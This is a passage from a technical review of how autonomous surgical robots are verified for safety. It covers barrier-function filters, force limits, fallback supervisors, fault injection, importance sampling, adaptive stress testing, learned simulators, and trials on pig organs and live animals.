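A tool that starts at distance h₀ from the boundary and always approaches at the maximum permitted speed is at distance h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds. This distance never reaches zero, and a slower tool stays farther away, which proves that the tool cannot reach the boundary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a filter that acted only at the boundary would be of little use because the robot could arrive there at full speed.

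In each control cycle, the policy outputs a movement and the filter searches for the closest permitted movement. Suppose the clip-and-cut robot's policy outputs a movement of 15 mm/s towards the main bile duct and 4 mm/s sideways. If the duct is 2 mm away, the filter reduces the speed towards it to 10 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The proof makes no assumption about the policy, so retraining the policy doesn't invalidate it.

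The arm must follow the corrected command. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), which covers removing growths from the gut lining through an endoscope, uses a version of the method that needs only a stable controller for the robot's velocity, not a full physical model of the robot. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, use the same version and specify that errors in the arm's velocity must decay at a rate faster than α. With α = 5 per second, the arm has to correct most of an error within a fifth of a second.

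Empleo and colleagues' filter keeps the tip of a suturing needle inside an egg-shaped region around the stitch, so that the robot can't pull the needle out and tear the tissue. They set the region by hand. Technical problems with the simulator kept them from running the filter live, so they applied it to a recorded movement. This confirms that the calculation works, but doesn't show whether it runs fast enough for live use.

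In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a filter on several kinds of policy, in simulation and on the research version of the da Vinci. They trained a second network to predict how the robot moves in response to a command, then tightened the barrier condition to account for the largest prediction errors they measured. A second barrier keeps the robot close to the states in the demonstrations, where the predictions should be reliable.

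Hu and colleagues' theorem states that a robot that starts in a safe state remains safe. But it assumes that the largest error they measured is also the largest that can occur. This is a statistical claim and, like any test result, may not hold in cases that were not tested. The theorem also assumes that the filter can always find a movement that satisfies both barriers. Hu and colleagues report a "near-zero" rate of violations in their experiments, but the rate would have been exactly zero if the theorem's assumptions had held throughout.

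A low α (γ in the paper) protects better but can keep the robot from finishing its task. Raising α from 5 to 25 reduced the average safety margin by about half.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

Hu and colleagues placed their forbidden zones, which were spheres and cylinders, in the scene themselves. In a patient, software has to find the main bile duct in the camera image and may put the boundary in the wrong place. The table shows what happens if the duct is 2 mm closer than the software's estimate, again with α = 5 per second.

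| Estimated distance | Fastest permitted approach | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 50 mm/s | 8 mm |
| 4 mm | 20 mm/s | 2 mm |
| 2 mm | 10 mm/s | 0 mm |
| 1 mm | 5 mm/s | 1 mm inside the duct |

When the estimated distance to the duct is 2 mm, the tool is already touching it, and the filter still lets the tool advance at 10 mm/s. Half a second later, the tool could be 1.8 mm inside the duct without having violated the barrier condition.

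If the designers know that the error in the estimated boundary never exceeds 2 mm, they can move the boundary outwards by 2 mm and restore the guarantee. The robot then can't work within 2 mm of the estimated boundary, which may prevent it from placing some clips because the cystic duct joins the main duct. The 2 mm figure must come from tests of the recognition software, so the proof is only as reliable as those tests.

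A wider margin doesn't help if the software confuses the two ducts. The filter then keeps the scissors away from the cystic duct but lets them reach the main duct, even though the proof remains valid. A barrier function therefore adds almost no protection against the most serious error in the clip-and-cut example.

Moving tissue complicates the condition further, since h also shrinks when the duct moves towards the tool. Suppose breathing pushes the duct towards the scissors at 10 mm/s. At a distance of 2 mm, this uses up the whole permitted approach speed, so the robot may not advance at all. At 1 mm, it has to retreat at 5 mm/s, which may be impossible if another organ is behind the tool or the tool is holding tissue. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a university project report, describes a moving boundary, or virtual fixture, for a beating heart, tried on a first-generation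 da Vinci. A heartbeat is fairly regular, but tissue that the robot is pulling on can shift without warning.

### Limits on force

A limit on position doesn't determine how hard a tool presses. If the robot aims for a point x millimetres beneath a surface, the robot and the tissue behave roughly like two springs in a row, and the force between them is

F = x / (1/k_robot + 1/k_tissue),

where each k is a stiffness in newtons per millimetre. The next table gives the force for an error of 1 mm. The stiffness values are round numbers for illustration.

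| | Soft tissue (0.5 N/mm) | Bone (500 N/mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff robot (100 N/mm) | 0.5 N | 83 N |
| Compliant robot (2 N/mm) | 0.4 N | 2 N |

An error that soft tissue absorbs can produce a large force on bone. Compliant control greatly reduces this force, but it makes little difference on soft tissue, which already gives way more easily than the robot. A compliant arm is also harder to position. At a stiffness of 2 N/mm, a 1 N pull from the tissue moves the tip by half a millimetre, and designers have to add this distance to the margin around the duct.

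The robot can also stop when a sensor measures too much force. This rule is easy to verify because it compares one number with a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the tissue. A threshold low enough to protect a bile duct might stop the robot whenever it lifts the liver.

ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots, doesn't supply that threshold. It bases its limits on the force and pressure at which a person starts to feel pain, and aims to prevent anything worse than slight bruising. A surgical blade meets exposed tissue instead of skin, and it concentrates its force on a tiny area. A force of 1 N on an edge with an area of 0.01 mm² produces 10,000 times the pressure it would over a square centimetre. A duct can also tear or leak at forces that would cause no pain on the skin, and a patient under anaesthesia can't report pain. Scissors are meant to cut tissue, so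 the question is whether they are cutting the right tissue.

The industrial limits are more relevant when a robot arm bumps into a nurse, who is awake, has intact skin at the point of contact and can step back. They are less suitable for an arm resting on the patient's body, because the patient can't move away and the pressure may last for an hour. Surgical robots have their own safety standard, IEC 80601-2-77.

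Another way to protect staff is to prevent contact with the robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a simulated warehouse in which software continuously checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker against limits from the standards for collaborative robots. Preventing contact is harder in an operating theatre because the human assistant has to stand next to the robot's arms.

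### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

A filter adjusts each command, but designers can also let a learned controller run freely and add a simpler one that takes over when something goes wrong. They then need to verify only the simpler controller and the switch between the two, provided that the switch happens early enough. If it takes 50 milliseconds to detect a problem and stop a tool moving at 20 mm/s, the tool travels up to 1 mm before it stops, so the takeover must begin at least 1 mm before the boundary.

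*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered safety design for a humanoid robot programmed to fetch supplies and hand them to a surgeon in a mock operating theatre. While the robot is walking, one layer slows it as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and commands zero speed at the edge. During a handover, a vision-language model (a large network trained on images and text) checks for unexpected movements or closeness and can make the robot back away. An independent supervisor, which can override both other layers, monitors force, joint speed and shaking in the joints. If any of these is abnormal, it stops the robot and blocks further movement until it receives an external signal to recover.

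The supervisor responded to a force in about 20 milliseconds on average, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds to respond to visual input. Jia and colleagues caution that the two times start from different triggers, but a hand moving at 100 mm/s travels 2 mm in the shorter time and almost half a metre in the longer one. The vision-language model is therefore too slow to prevent a sudden collision, and the supervisor reacts only once there is a force to measure.

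The team ran five trials in which the danger was outside the cameras' view. The robot responded protectively in 40% of them with the supervisor off and in all of them with it on. By the zero-failure formula, five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Jia and colleagues don't offer a formal proof, and the layer that monitors the handover is a learned model. But the supervisor consists of a few thresholds and a rule for staying stopped, which is simple enough to verify. A proof could establish that no command to move gets through after an alarm, but not that the alarm comes before someone is hurt. Hardware can also fall short of what the designers assumed. In another project from the workshop report, on a robot arm that grasps space debris, engineers found that the limits of the physical equipment conflicted with some requirements that had seemed satisfied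 in simulation.

### When stopping is not safe

The *RoboAssist* supervisor stops the robot at every alarm, which makes sense for a machine carrying gauze across a room. But the clip-and-cut robot may be holding tissue when the alarm comes, and the patient keeps breathing. Suppose its arm freezes while gripping the gallbladder, and breathing moves the organ by 10 mm. With the stiffness values used above, a stiff arm pulls on the tissue with about 5 N, and the compliant arm with 4 N. To bring the force below 1 N, the arm has to be much softer than the tissue, at about 0.1 N/mm.

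Letting go isn't always safe either. If the robot has grasped a bleeding artery, opening the grip restarts the bleeding. If it withdraws without opening the grip, it may tear the vessel. The right response depends on what the robot is doing when the alarm comes:

| Moment of the alarm | Danger if the robot freezes | Possible safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Open scissors near the duct | Breathing moves the duct into the blades | Back away, then close the blades |
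| Gallbladder held under tension | The tissue tears at the grip | Keep the grip and let the arm yield |
| Clip half closed | The clip slips or damages the duct | Finish closing it, if it is on the right duct |
| Duct half cut | Bile leaks out | Hold the tissue gently until the surgeon takes over |

Finishing the clip is safer only if the clip is on the cystic duct. If the alarm went off because the software could not reliably identify the duct, the backup controller cannot determine whether to close the clip or open it. A controller simple enough for engineers to verify cannot recognise anatomy, because that would require another learned system.

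Drones pose a similar problem because they can't safely switch off in mid-air. The workshop report describes a drone for inspecting underground mines that must fly back the way it came and land safely if it loses its signal. The route is known to be passable because the drone has just flown it. A surgical robot can't always retrace its path, since tissue may have moved into the space behind it, and it can't undo a cut.

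After a stop that blocks all movement, the surgeon needs a way to regain control of the arm. Blocking only the policy's commands would be better, because the manual controls would still work and the surgeon could take over with the instrument in place. The barrier filter could also stay on, since Empleo and colleagues note that theirs can be active while a surgeon controls the robot by hand. But if a misplaced filter boundary caused the alarm, the filter may keep the surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel. The surgeon therefore needs a way to switch the filter off, after which the proof no longer protects the patient.

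## Simulation and deliberate fault injection

Engineers can run the whole system in simulation to see what happens when a filter's boundary is in the wrong place. The simulation uses the real control software with artificial camera images and a computer model of the arm and tissue.

Simulation is attractive mainly because dangerous conditions are rare. If a combination of faults arises in one operation in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 operations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a simulator, an engineer can create it in every run and repeat the run exactly with a repaired controller, without harming anyone.

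### Injecting a fault

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a working system and recording the response. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) automated this procedure for the RAVEN II, a research robot for teleoperated surgery. The researchers analysed how the robot could cause harm and stored the scenarios in a library. For each scenario, their software inserted a fault while the robot was running, then saved the robot's path and any errors it detected. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) used a simpler method on a simulated RAVEN II. The researchers altered the gripper's angle and position in recordings of normal movements, then sent the altered movements to the control software.

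The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A camera that freezes for half a second while the clip-and-cut robot waits does no harm. If it freezes while the scissors advance at 10 mm/s, they travel 5 mm before the policy receives a new image. Some faults are also much easier to imitate than others:

| Fault | How engineers can inject it | What the imitation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Repeat the last image while the arm keeps moving | Very little |
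| Slipping cable | Make a joint move less than commanded | Errors that change with the arm's position and earlier movements |
| Wrong calibration | Shift the camera from where the software assumes it is | Gradual drift during the operation |
| Smoke | Whiten and blur the image | How smoke gathers at a hot instrument and clears |
| Sudden bleeding | Paint blood over the image | Pooling, and the need to stop the bleeding |

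*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a run-time monitor, software that watches for failures, by injecting several of these faults. Learned policies picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and others pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a small tube on the research version of the da Vinci. The team froze the camera, added blood droplets and blur to the images, made the needle slip in the gripper, and changed how far the arm moved in response to a command.

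This produced 230 failures, and the team added 90 that had occurred without fault injection. Using the wrist camera, the monitor missed 3 of the 230 induced failures and 11 of the 90 natural ones. A developer who had tested only with injected faults would have expected the monitor to miss about 1 failure in 77, but it missed about 1 in 8 natural failures. Nine of the 11 natural failures it missed were misalignments, such as a ring that wasn't over its post, and the team had not injected that kind of error.

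Engineers learn more from a fault if they vary its size. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, trained a policy in simulation and then disturbed the physical robot as it placed a peg on a stick. The policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the camera in its original position, 17 after the camera was moved 1 cm and 13 after it was moved 3 cm. It succeeded in 14 trials when the camera was turned by 5 degrees and 8 when it was turned by 10. The simulated training had included rotations of up to 10 degrees, so training on a disturbance doesn't guarantee that a policy can cope with it on a real robot. The policy also relied on five tracked points on the instrument, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials when the team hid two of them.

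Errors from the da Vinci's cables are harder to reproduce. The cables move the instruments, and their stretch and friction make the joint sensors unreliable. Yan and colleagues imitated this in training with a random, fixed offset of up to 0.05 radians per joint, which would move the end of a 100 mm lever by up to 5 mm. Real cable errors, however, vary with the arm's position and its earlier movements. *Improving the realism of robotic surgery simulation* (2024) therefore used a learned model of the real robot's positioning errors to give the simulated robot a similar pattern of errors.

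A policy can also look robust because the test resembles its training. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025) reports only a minor loss of performance under five kinds of disturbance, but the camera and movement errors in the test matched those used in training. In *SuFIA-BC* (2025), a policy with several cameras withstood small camera shifts much better than a policy with one, but the test did not shift its wrist cameras. A fairer test would include faults kept out of training and disturb every sensor the policy uses.

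### Estimating a rare failure rate with importance sampling

Fault injection shows whether the robot fails when a fault occurs, but a safety claim also needs to account for how often the fault occurs. Importance sampling combines the two. Engineers make rare conditions common in the simulator, then give each run a weight that corrects for the exaggeration:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

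Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds. The conditions in that run are xᵢ, and p and q are their probabilities in real operations and in the simulation.

Suppose smoke blocks the view in 1% of gallbladder operations, the camera calibration is independently wrong in 1%, and the clip-and-cut robot fails only in half of the operations where both happen. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005%. Ordinary simulation would produce one failure in 20,000 runs on average.

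The engineers instead give each fault a 50% chance in the simulator. Of 1,000 runs, about 250 have both faults, and about 125 of those fail. Each of these failures has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004, so the estimate is 125 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.005%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.9 million runs to be as precise.

The result depends on p, which the simulator can't supply. Suppose staff often knock the camera out of alignment while wiping smoke residue off the lens, so the calibration is wrong in 10% of smoky operations. The true failure rate is then 0.05%, ten times the estimate, even though the simulation results would not change.

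The weights can also make the estimate unstable. A run with neither fault has a weight of (0.99/0.5)² = 3.92, so a single failure in such a run would raise the estimate from 0.005% to about 0.4%. The engineers would then need many more runs under ordinary conditions to find out whether that failure was a fluke.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Importance sampling works well only if engineers already know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to find them. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a puff of smoke or a small movement of the duct. The simulator applies it, lets the robot respond, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether the robot has failed. The algorithm repeats this until the robot fails or time runs out, then uses the result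 to choose better disturbances in the next run.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the goal as an optimisation problem: among all sequences of events that end in failure, find the most probable one. If the disturbances are independent, the quantity to maximise is

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

Suppose a 10 mm jolt of the camera might make the clip-and-cut robot miss its target, but has a probability of only one in a million. If three independent 3 mm shifts have the same effect and each has a probability of one in 20, the probability of all three is one in 8,000. A search for the most likely failures should rank the three small shifts above the jolt, though an engineer looking for dramatic accidents could easily overlook them.

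At first, most runs end without a failure and give the algorithm little to learn from. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a penalty for such runs and an optional term that ranks them. For this robot, that term could be the smallest distance between the scissors and the main duct. Monte Carlo tree search is a common search method. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), it builds a tree of possible sequences and concentrates on promising branches, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it can also test policies too large for formal verification.

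However, the probability of the most likely path is not the overall failure rate. If 100 other paths each have a probability of one in 80,000, together they are ten times as probable as the path the search found.

A related search exposed failures in a simulated eye-surgery robot. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested whether the robot's controller, which is conventional software, could withdraw a needle through an entry channel 0.5 mm in radius without touching the eye wall. Each test started from a different needle direction and depth. The researchers divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and the failures into seven patterns, then compared random testing, one test per cell, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies earlier test cases and favours those that lead to failure.

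| Method | Tests | Cells visited (average per run) | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 of 7 |
| One test per cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 of 7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 of 7 |

Testing every cell of the test space missed four of the seven failure patterns because two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures. A developer's claim to have covered 100% of the test space is therefore weak evidence unless the cells are so small that the robot behaves the same way throughout each one. The genetic algorithm found all seven patterns, but one of them only once. Its 89% failure rate doesn't show how often the robot would fail with patients, because the algorithm was designed to concentrate on dangerous positions.

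Jiang and colleagues also compared a repaired controller with an older version that had a known defect near the motors' limits. In random testing, the defective version failed in 3.33% of tests and the repaired one in 3.39%, so the totals did not reveal the defect. The genetic algorithm put 13 to 14 times as many tests near the motor limits and found failure rates of 91.3% and 89.5%, respectively. These rates still don't show which failures the defect caused. The team has not shown that the search works as well on a physical robot.

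### What surgical simulators represent badly

The needle test depends mostly on geometry, which computers handle well, but clipping and cutting a duct also depend on how tissue behaves. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note that even advanced simulators that support cutting and suturing lack realistic models of complex, multi-material tissue.

Physics-based simulators often divide an organ into small elements and calculate how each one deforms. A tear creates new surfaces, so the software has to split elements during the simulation, and the tear may start at a weak spot that isn't in the model. Bleeding adds a fluid that pools, clots and hides the instruments, and the rate of bleeding depends on the vessel and the patient's blood pressure. Friction helps determine whether a clip stays on the duct, and it changes when bile or blood wets the surface. A simulator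 with the wrong friction value may show a clip staying in place when a real one would slide off.

Simulation can also fail to cover differences between patients. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained in simulation to steer a catheter through the veins of the brain. The team had only two vein models, so they trained on one and varied it by stretching, rotating and resizing the vessels. On the longer of two routes, the controller succeeded in 85.6% of 250 simulated runs in the training anatomy but only 42.0% in the other. The random variations evidently did not prepare it for a different patient. The team also tuned friction and device stiffness by hand until the simulation resembled the real devices. On plastic models of the veins, 14 of 20 runs succeeded, but a failure predictor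 that had worked well in simulation gave high risk estimates during some of the successful runs.

### Simulators learned from video

Zbinden and colleagues trained a video model on recordings from the research da Vinci instead of writing equations for tissue. The model receives the current image and the robot's next 12 movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy under test then chooses its next movements from the last of these images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

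The team compared this simulator with the real robot on four suturing tasks, using three policies at two stages of training. Success rates in the simulator correlated with those on the robot at 0.72, where 1 is perfect. This made the simulator useful for deciding which policy to try first, but its success rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. When the team trained the simulator without examples of failure, the average error rose to 32.5 points. An error of 14 points is about 60 times the laparoscopic injury rate of 0.23%, so this simulator can't show that a robot meets a target that low.

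The researchers also tested a single-camera version of Kim and colleagues' gallbladder policy. It succeeded in 8 of 9 clipping and cutting trials in the simulator and 7 of 9 on real pig organs, but nine trials are too few to establish that the simulated and real results agree. More importantly, the gallbladder recordings used to train the simulator contained successes and recoveries but no failed episodes. Leaving out failed episodes had more than doubled the error on the suturing tasks.

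Testing a learned policy in a learned simulator is partly circular. The simulator was trained on the gallbladder recordings that Kim and colleagues had collected for their policy. If these recordings contain no duct that joins unusually low, the policy may fail to recognise one and the simulator may never generate one. The policy would then pass the test because it never encountered such a duct. Separate training data would reduce this problem, but both data sets could still lack the same rare anatomy.

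Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. In *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), experts assessed generated surgical videos and found that they looked photorealistic but showed surgical actions and their consequences incorrectly. *Surgical Video Generation From Diffusion to World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the usual scores for video quality don't measure whether the anatomy or the procedure makes sense. A video in which a cut duct never leaks could therefore still score well.

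### How a simulation earns credibility

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the decision it informs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built its 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, around this principle. The table applies the standard's main steps to a physics-based simulator for the clip-and-cut robot.

| Step | Clip-and-cut example |
|---|---|
| State the question | Do the scissors stay clear of the main duct if the camera calibration is wrong by up to 2 mm? |
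| Define the context of use | Simulation covers the full range of errors, and tests on pig organs cover a few of them |
| Assess the model risk | A wrong answer could cause severe injury, but the pig tests provide a second source of evidence |
| Set credibility goals | Predicted scissor positions must match measured ones to within 0.5 mm |
| Verify | Check the code, then halve the time step and confirm that the result barely changes |
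| Validate | Compare predictions with new experiments on pig organs |
| Judge applicability | Decide whether pig ducts are similar enough to the human ducts in the conditions of use |

Model risk combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. If the developer dropped the pig tests, the decision would depend more on the simulation, which would then need stronger validation. If the evidence is too weak, the developer can improve the model, collect more data or narrow the question. For example, the simulation might support a claim about calibration errors but not one about bleeding.

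The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, follows the same risk-based approach. It distinguishes calibration, in which engineers adjust a model to fit known data, from validation against independent data. If engineers tune friction until a simulated catheter behaves like a real one, they are calibrating the model, so the match is weak evidence that the model will predict a new case correctly.

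The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes statistical and machine-learning models. It therefore covers a simulator that calculates the forces on a duct, but not a video model like Zbinden and colleagues'. Developers could still use the V&V 40 questions for a learned simulator, but they would have no equations to check and would have to rely much more on comparisons with real operations.

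### Failures nobody modelled

Even a credible simulation covers only the conditions its makers included. The robot's overall failure rate is

Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition) + P(unmodelled) × P(failure | unmodelled),

where the sum runs over the modelled conditions. Simulation can help with the sum but provides no estimate for the last term. If unmodelled conditions arise in 1% of operations and the robot fails in a quarter of them, they add 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate, which is more than the entire laparoscopic injury rate.

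A search in simulation can find failures that its designers did not expect. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, some needles left the eye safely, moved back into the entry channel and then hit the wall. But no search can find a clip that slides off a wet duct if the simulator does not model wetness. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) warns that such gaps between simulation and reality can leave failures undiscovered even after exhaustive simulation, and that a scenario that is safe in simulation may fail on the real system.

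Recordings of real operations can show how incomplete the list of conditions is. The Good–Turing estimate gives the rate at which new kinds of disturbance should appear by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of operations. If 1,000 recorded gallbladder operations contain 12 kinds of disturbance that each occurred once, the next 1,000 should bring roughly 12 new kinds. Engineers can add known disturbances to the simulator, but they need physical experiments to find out how the robot responds to conditions they cannot yet model.

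## Experiments on models, animal tissue and live animals

Physical experiments test the system on real material that stretches, slips and tears, instead of in a simulator. They are slow and expensive, so most studies include no more than 20 trials of a task. Their value as safety evidence depends heavily on how much of the work people did before the robot started.

### STAR: suturing the bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. Uneven stitches can let the bowel's contents leak into the abdomen. The 2016 version sutured a pig's intestine but needed human intervention and a larger incision, according to NVIDIA. The 2022 version works by keyhole surgery. According to Khanna and colleagues, a neural network uses the camera picture and near-infrared markers on the bowel to locate where the stitches should go and follow the tissue as it moves. The surgeon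 selects a suture plan and can modify it. The robot then sews in time with the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helps it keep the thread at the right tension. In phantoms and live pigs, the results were comparable to manual keyhole surgery.

STAR therefore handled living, moving tissue years before learned policies did. But it used markers to find the tissue, and a surgeon approved its plan, so its results are evidence about tracking and stitching rather than recognising anatomy. The Independent reports that an earlier robot of this kind worked in a highly controlled environment. A similar robot for clipping and cutting the cystic duct would need someone to mark the duct first, which would leave the most dangerous decision, identifying the duct, to the surgeon.

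### SRT-H: clipping and cutting on pig organs

Kim and colleagues' robot, SRT-H, works without markers. It succeeded eight times in a row, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. The details of the experiment are more informative than the number of successes.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the study, explains how the two policies work together. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest endoscope images. It outputs an instruction for the current step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also sets a flag that determines which of the two the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy uses that instruction and the current camera images to generate about two seconds of movement.

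To teach the robot to recover, the demonstrators deliberately put the instruments into bad positions, such as those after a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 13,200 normal and 5,200 recovery demonstrations on 34 pig organs. The recovery demonstrations supply some of the examples that recordings of skilled surgeons lack. However, the demonstrators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, and one of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so the policy learned mainly from one person's way of moving the instruments.

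The task has 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a starting position. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube (usually the cystic duct) and cuts it. It does the same on the right tube (usually the artery that supplies the gallbladder). After each clip or cut, it returns to the starting position.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight organs, none of which had appeared in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Videos from Kim and colleagues show the grasper missing the gallbladder, the clip applier overshooting its target, and the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. Kim and colleagues count these operations as successes because the robot recovered. A safety assessor should also count the roughly 48 corrections, because each one depended on the robot's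 high-level policy detecting a problem. The policy has to do this before the tool closes, since a later instruction cannot undo a cut.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy, tested by itself, predicted the next step with 97% accuracy, the correction flag with 95% and the corrective instruction with 70%. At 20 decisions a minute, a 5% error rate would produce about one wrong flag a minute. The robot probably tolerated such errors because it received a new instruction three seconds later. A new instruction helps while the robot is approaching the duct but may come too late once the scissors start to close.

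The claim that the robot operated "without human intervention" applies only to its own movements. People prepared the organs beforehand, and they loaded the clips and exchanged the tools while the robot paused. Hansen and colleagues report that, for the training recordings, a person dissected the tissue until the duct and the artery were clearly visible as two separate tubes. A third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported the tissue, and the camera stayed in one place. The test organs were probably prepared in much the same way.

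A clamp closed the open end of the cystic duct to keep bile from running out, which suggests that the duct no longer led to the main bile duct. If so, the robot had no main duct to injure. It had to clip and cut both of the tubes in front of it, so mistaking one for the other would have done little harm. The eight operations are good evidence that the robot can reach, clip and cut a tube that someone has exposed, but almost no evidence that it can avoid the wrong duct.

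The organs also lacked blood flow, breathing and a heartbeat. An artery without pressure doesn't bleed, so a loose clip on it may look the same as a tight one. The robot still succeeded when the team changed its starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, but dye only changes the colour of the scene, whereas a bleeding vessel keeps adding blood. Breathing would also move the duct. At 12 breaths a minute, the duct can travel from one end of its range to the other in two and a half seconds, less than the time between two high-level decisions, so the low-level policy would have to follow the movement by itself.

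In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter paths but took about 41% longer. The team had modified the instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting, which allowed SRT-H and the surgeon to work on the same organs. The comparison therefore measured only movement and did not test whether clips held.

The robot with the perfect record also had cameras on its instruments. ZME Science points out that these are too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery, so this version could not be used in patients. Without the cameras, the robot succeeded in only 7 of 9 clipping and cutting trials, the result that Zbinden and colleagues used to check their simulator.

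### Gallbladders, eyes and appendixes in live animals

In December 2025 a team at Shanghai MicroPort MedBot reportedly removed the gallbladder of a live pig with the company's Toumai robot. Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, summarises the reports and notes that no peer-reviewed paper had followed. The robot's AI model, Neuron, had learned from 23,000 recorded operations. It completed 88% of the surgical steps at the first attempt and the rest with "minimal correction".

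The company is the only source for these figures. Without a published protocol, outsiders can't check how many steps there were, what counted as a correction, how much blood the pig lost or how it fared afterwards. The operation would be an advance on SRT-H because it involved bleeding and breathing. But one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and the company did not have to disclose any earlier attempts.

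In January 2026, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published results for ARISE, a robot that gives injections inside the eye. It combines several camera views with other sensors to locate its instrument, which is difficult at this scale. Quast reports success rates of 100% for injections under the retina and into two kinds of retinal vein, in excised pig eyes and in live animals. The strength of this result depends on the number of eyes, which the summary doesn't give.

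ARISE's positioning errors were 79.87% smaller than those of manual injection and 54.61% smaller than those of teleoperation. If both figures refer to the same measure, teleoperation's errors were about 56% smaller than those of manual injection. Much of ARISE's improvement over manual injection may therefore come from the steadiness of the robot arm rather than from autonomy.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings and used it to control a robot operating on four other live rabbits. The robot used electrosurgery, which divides tissue with an electric current, and completed the operation in three of the four. With one failure in four trials, the true failure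 rate could be as high as 75%.

A surgeon supervised the robot and pressed a key to select each phase of the operation: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut and cutting. The team had trained software to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the operations. A recording made with the original endoscope would not have revealed this problem.

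The robot could switch on the current only if the policy's request exceeded a threshold and occurred twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it. A clip-and-cut robot could use similar conditions to require the surgeon's approval for each cut. The safety of the cut would then depend on both the policy and the surgeon's judgement, so a trial of the two together would not show how the policy performs alone.

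Yee and colleagues also found reasons to distrust easier tests. Training the policy on rabbit cadavers first did not change any of its decisions in the live animals. They also compared 31 designs in the simulator. Those that reproduced the recorded movements more accurately tended to be less safe when they controlled the robot, so a low error on recorded data is poor evidence of safe behaviour.

The same paper describes earlier work by Long and colleagues, who trained policies in simulation and used them in a live animal to assist by holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. Their robot did not use electrosurgery.

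### Bone cuts and phantom tasks

Bone stretches and bleeds less than the tissue around a gallbladder, and cameras can track it with markers. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these advantages in a robot that makes the six flat cuts for a knee replacement. The team trained it on recordings of 21 operations on patients. The policy combines preoperative scans with live tracking and outputs commands to move, align or cut. Separate rules block a cut until the saw is aligned.

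The team tested the robot in seven runs on artificial knees, making six cuts in each. Four of the cuts succeeded in every run, but the other two each failed in three runs. The overall success rate of 86% is the average over the six cuts, whereas a patient needs all six to succeed. Four of the seven knees had six good cuts if the two cuts failed in the same runs, but only one did if they failed in different runs.

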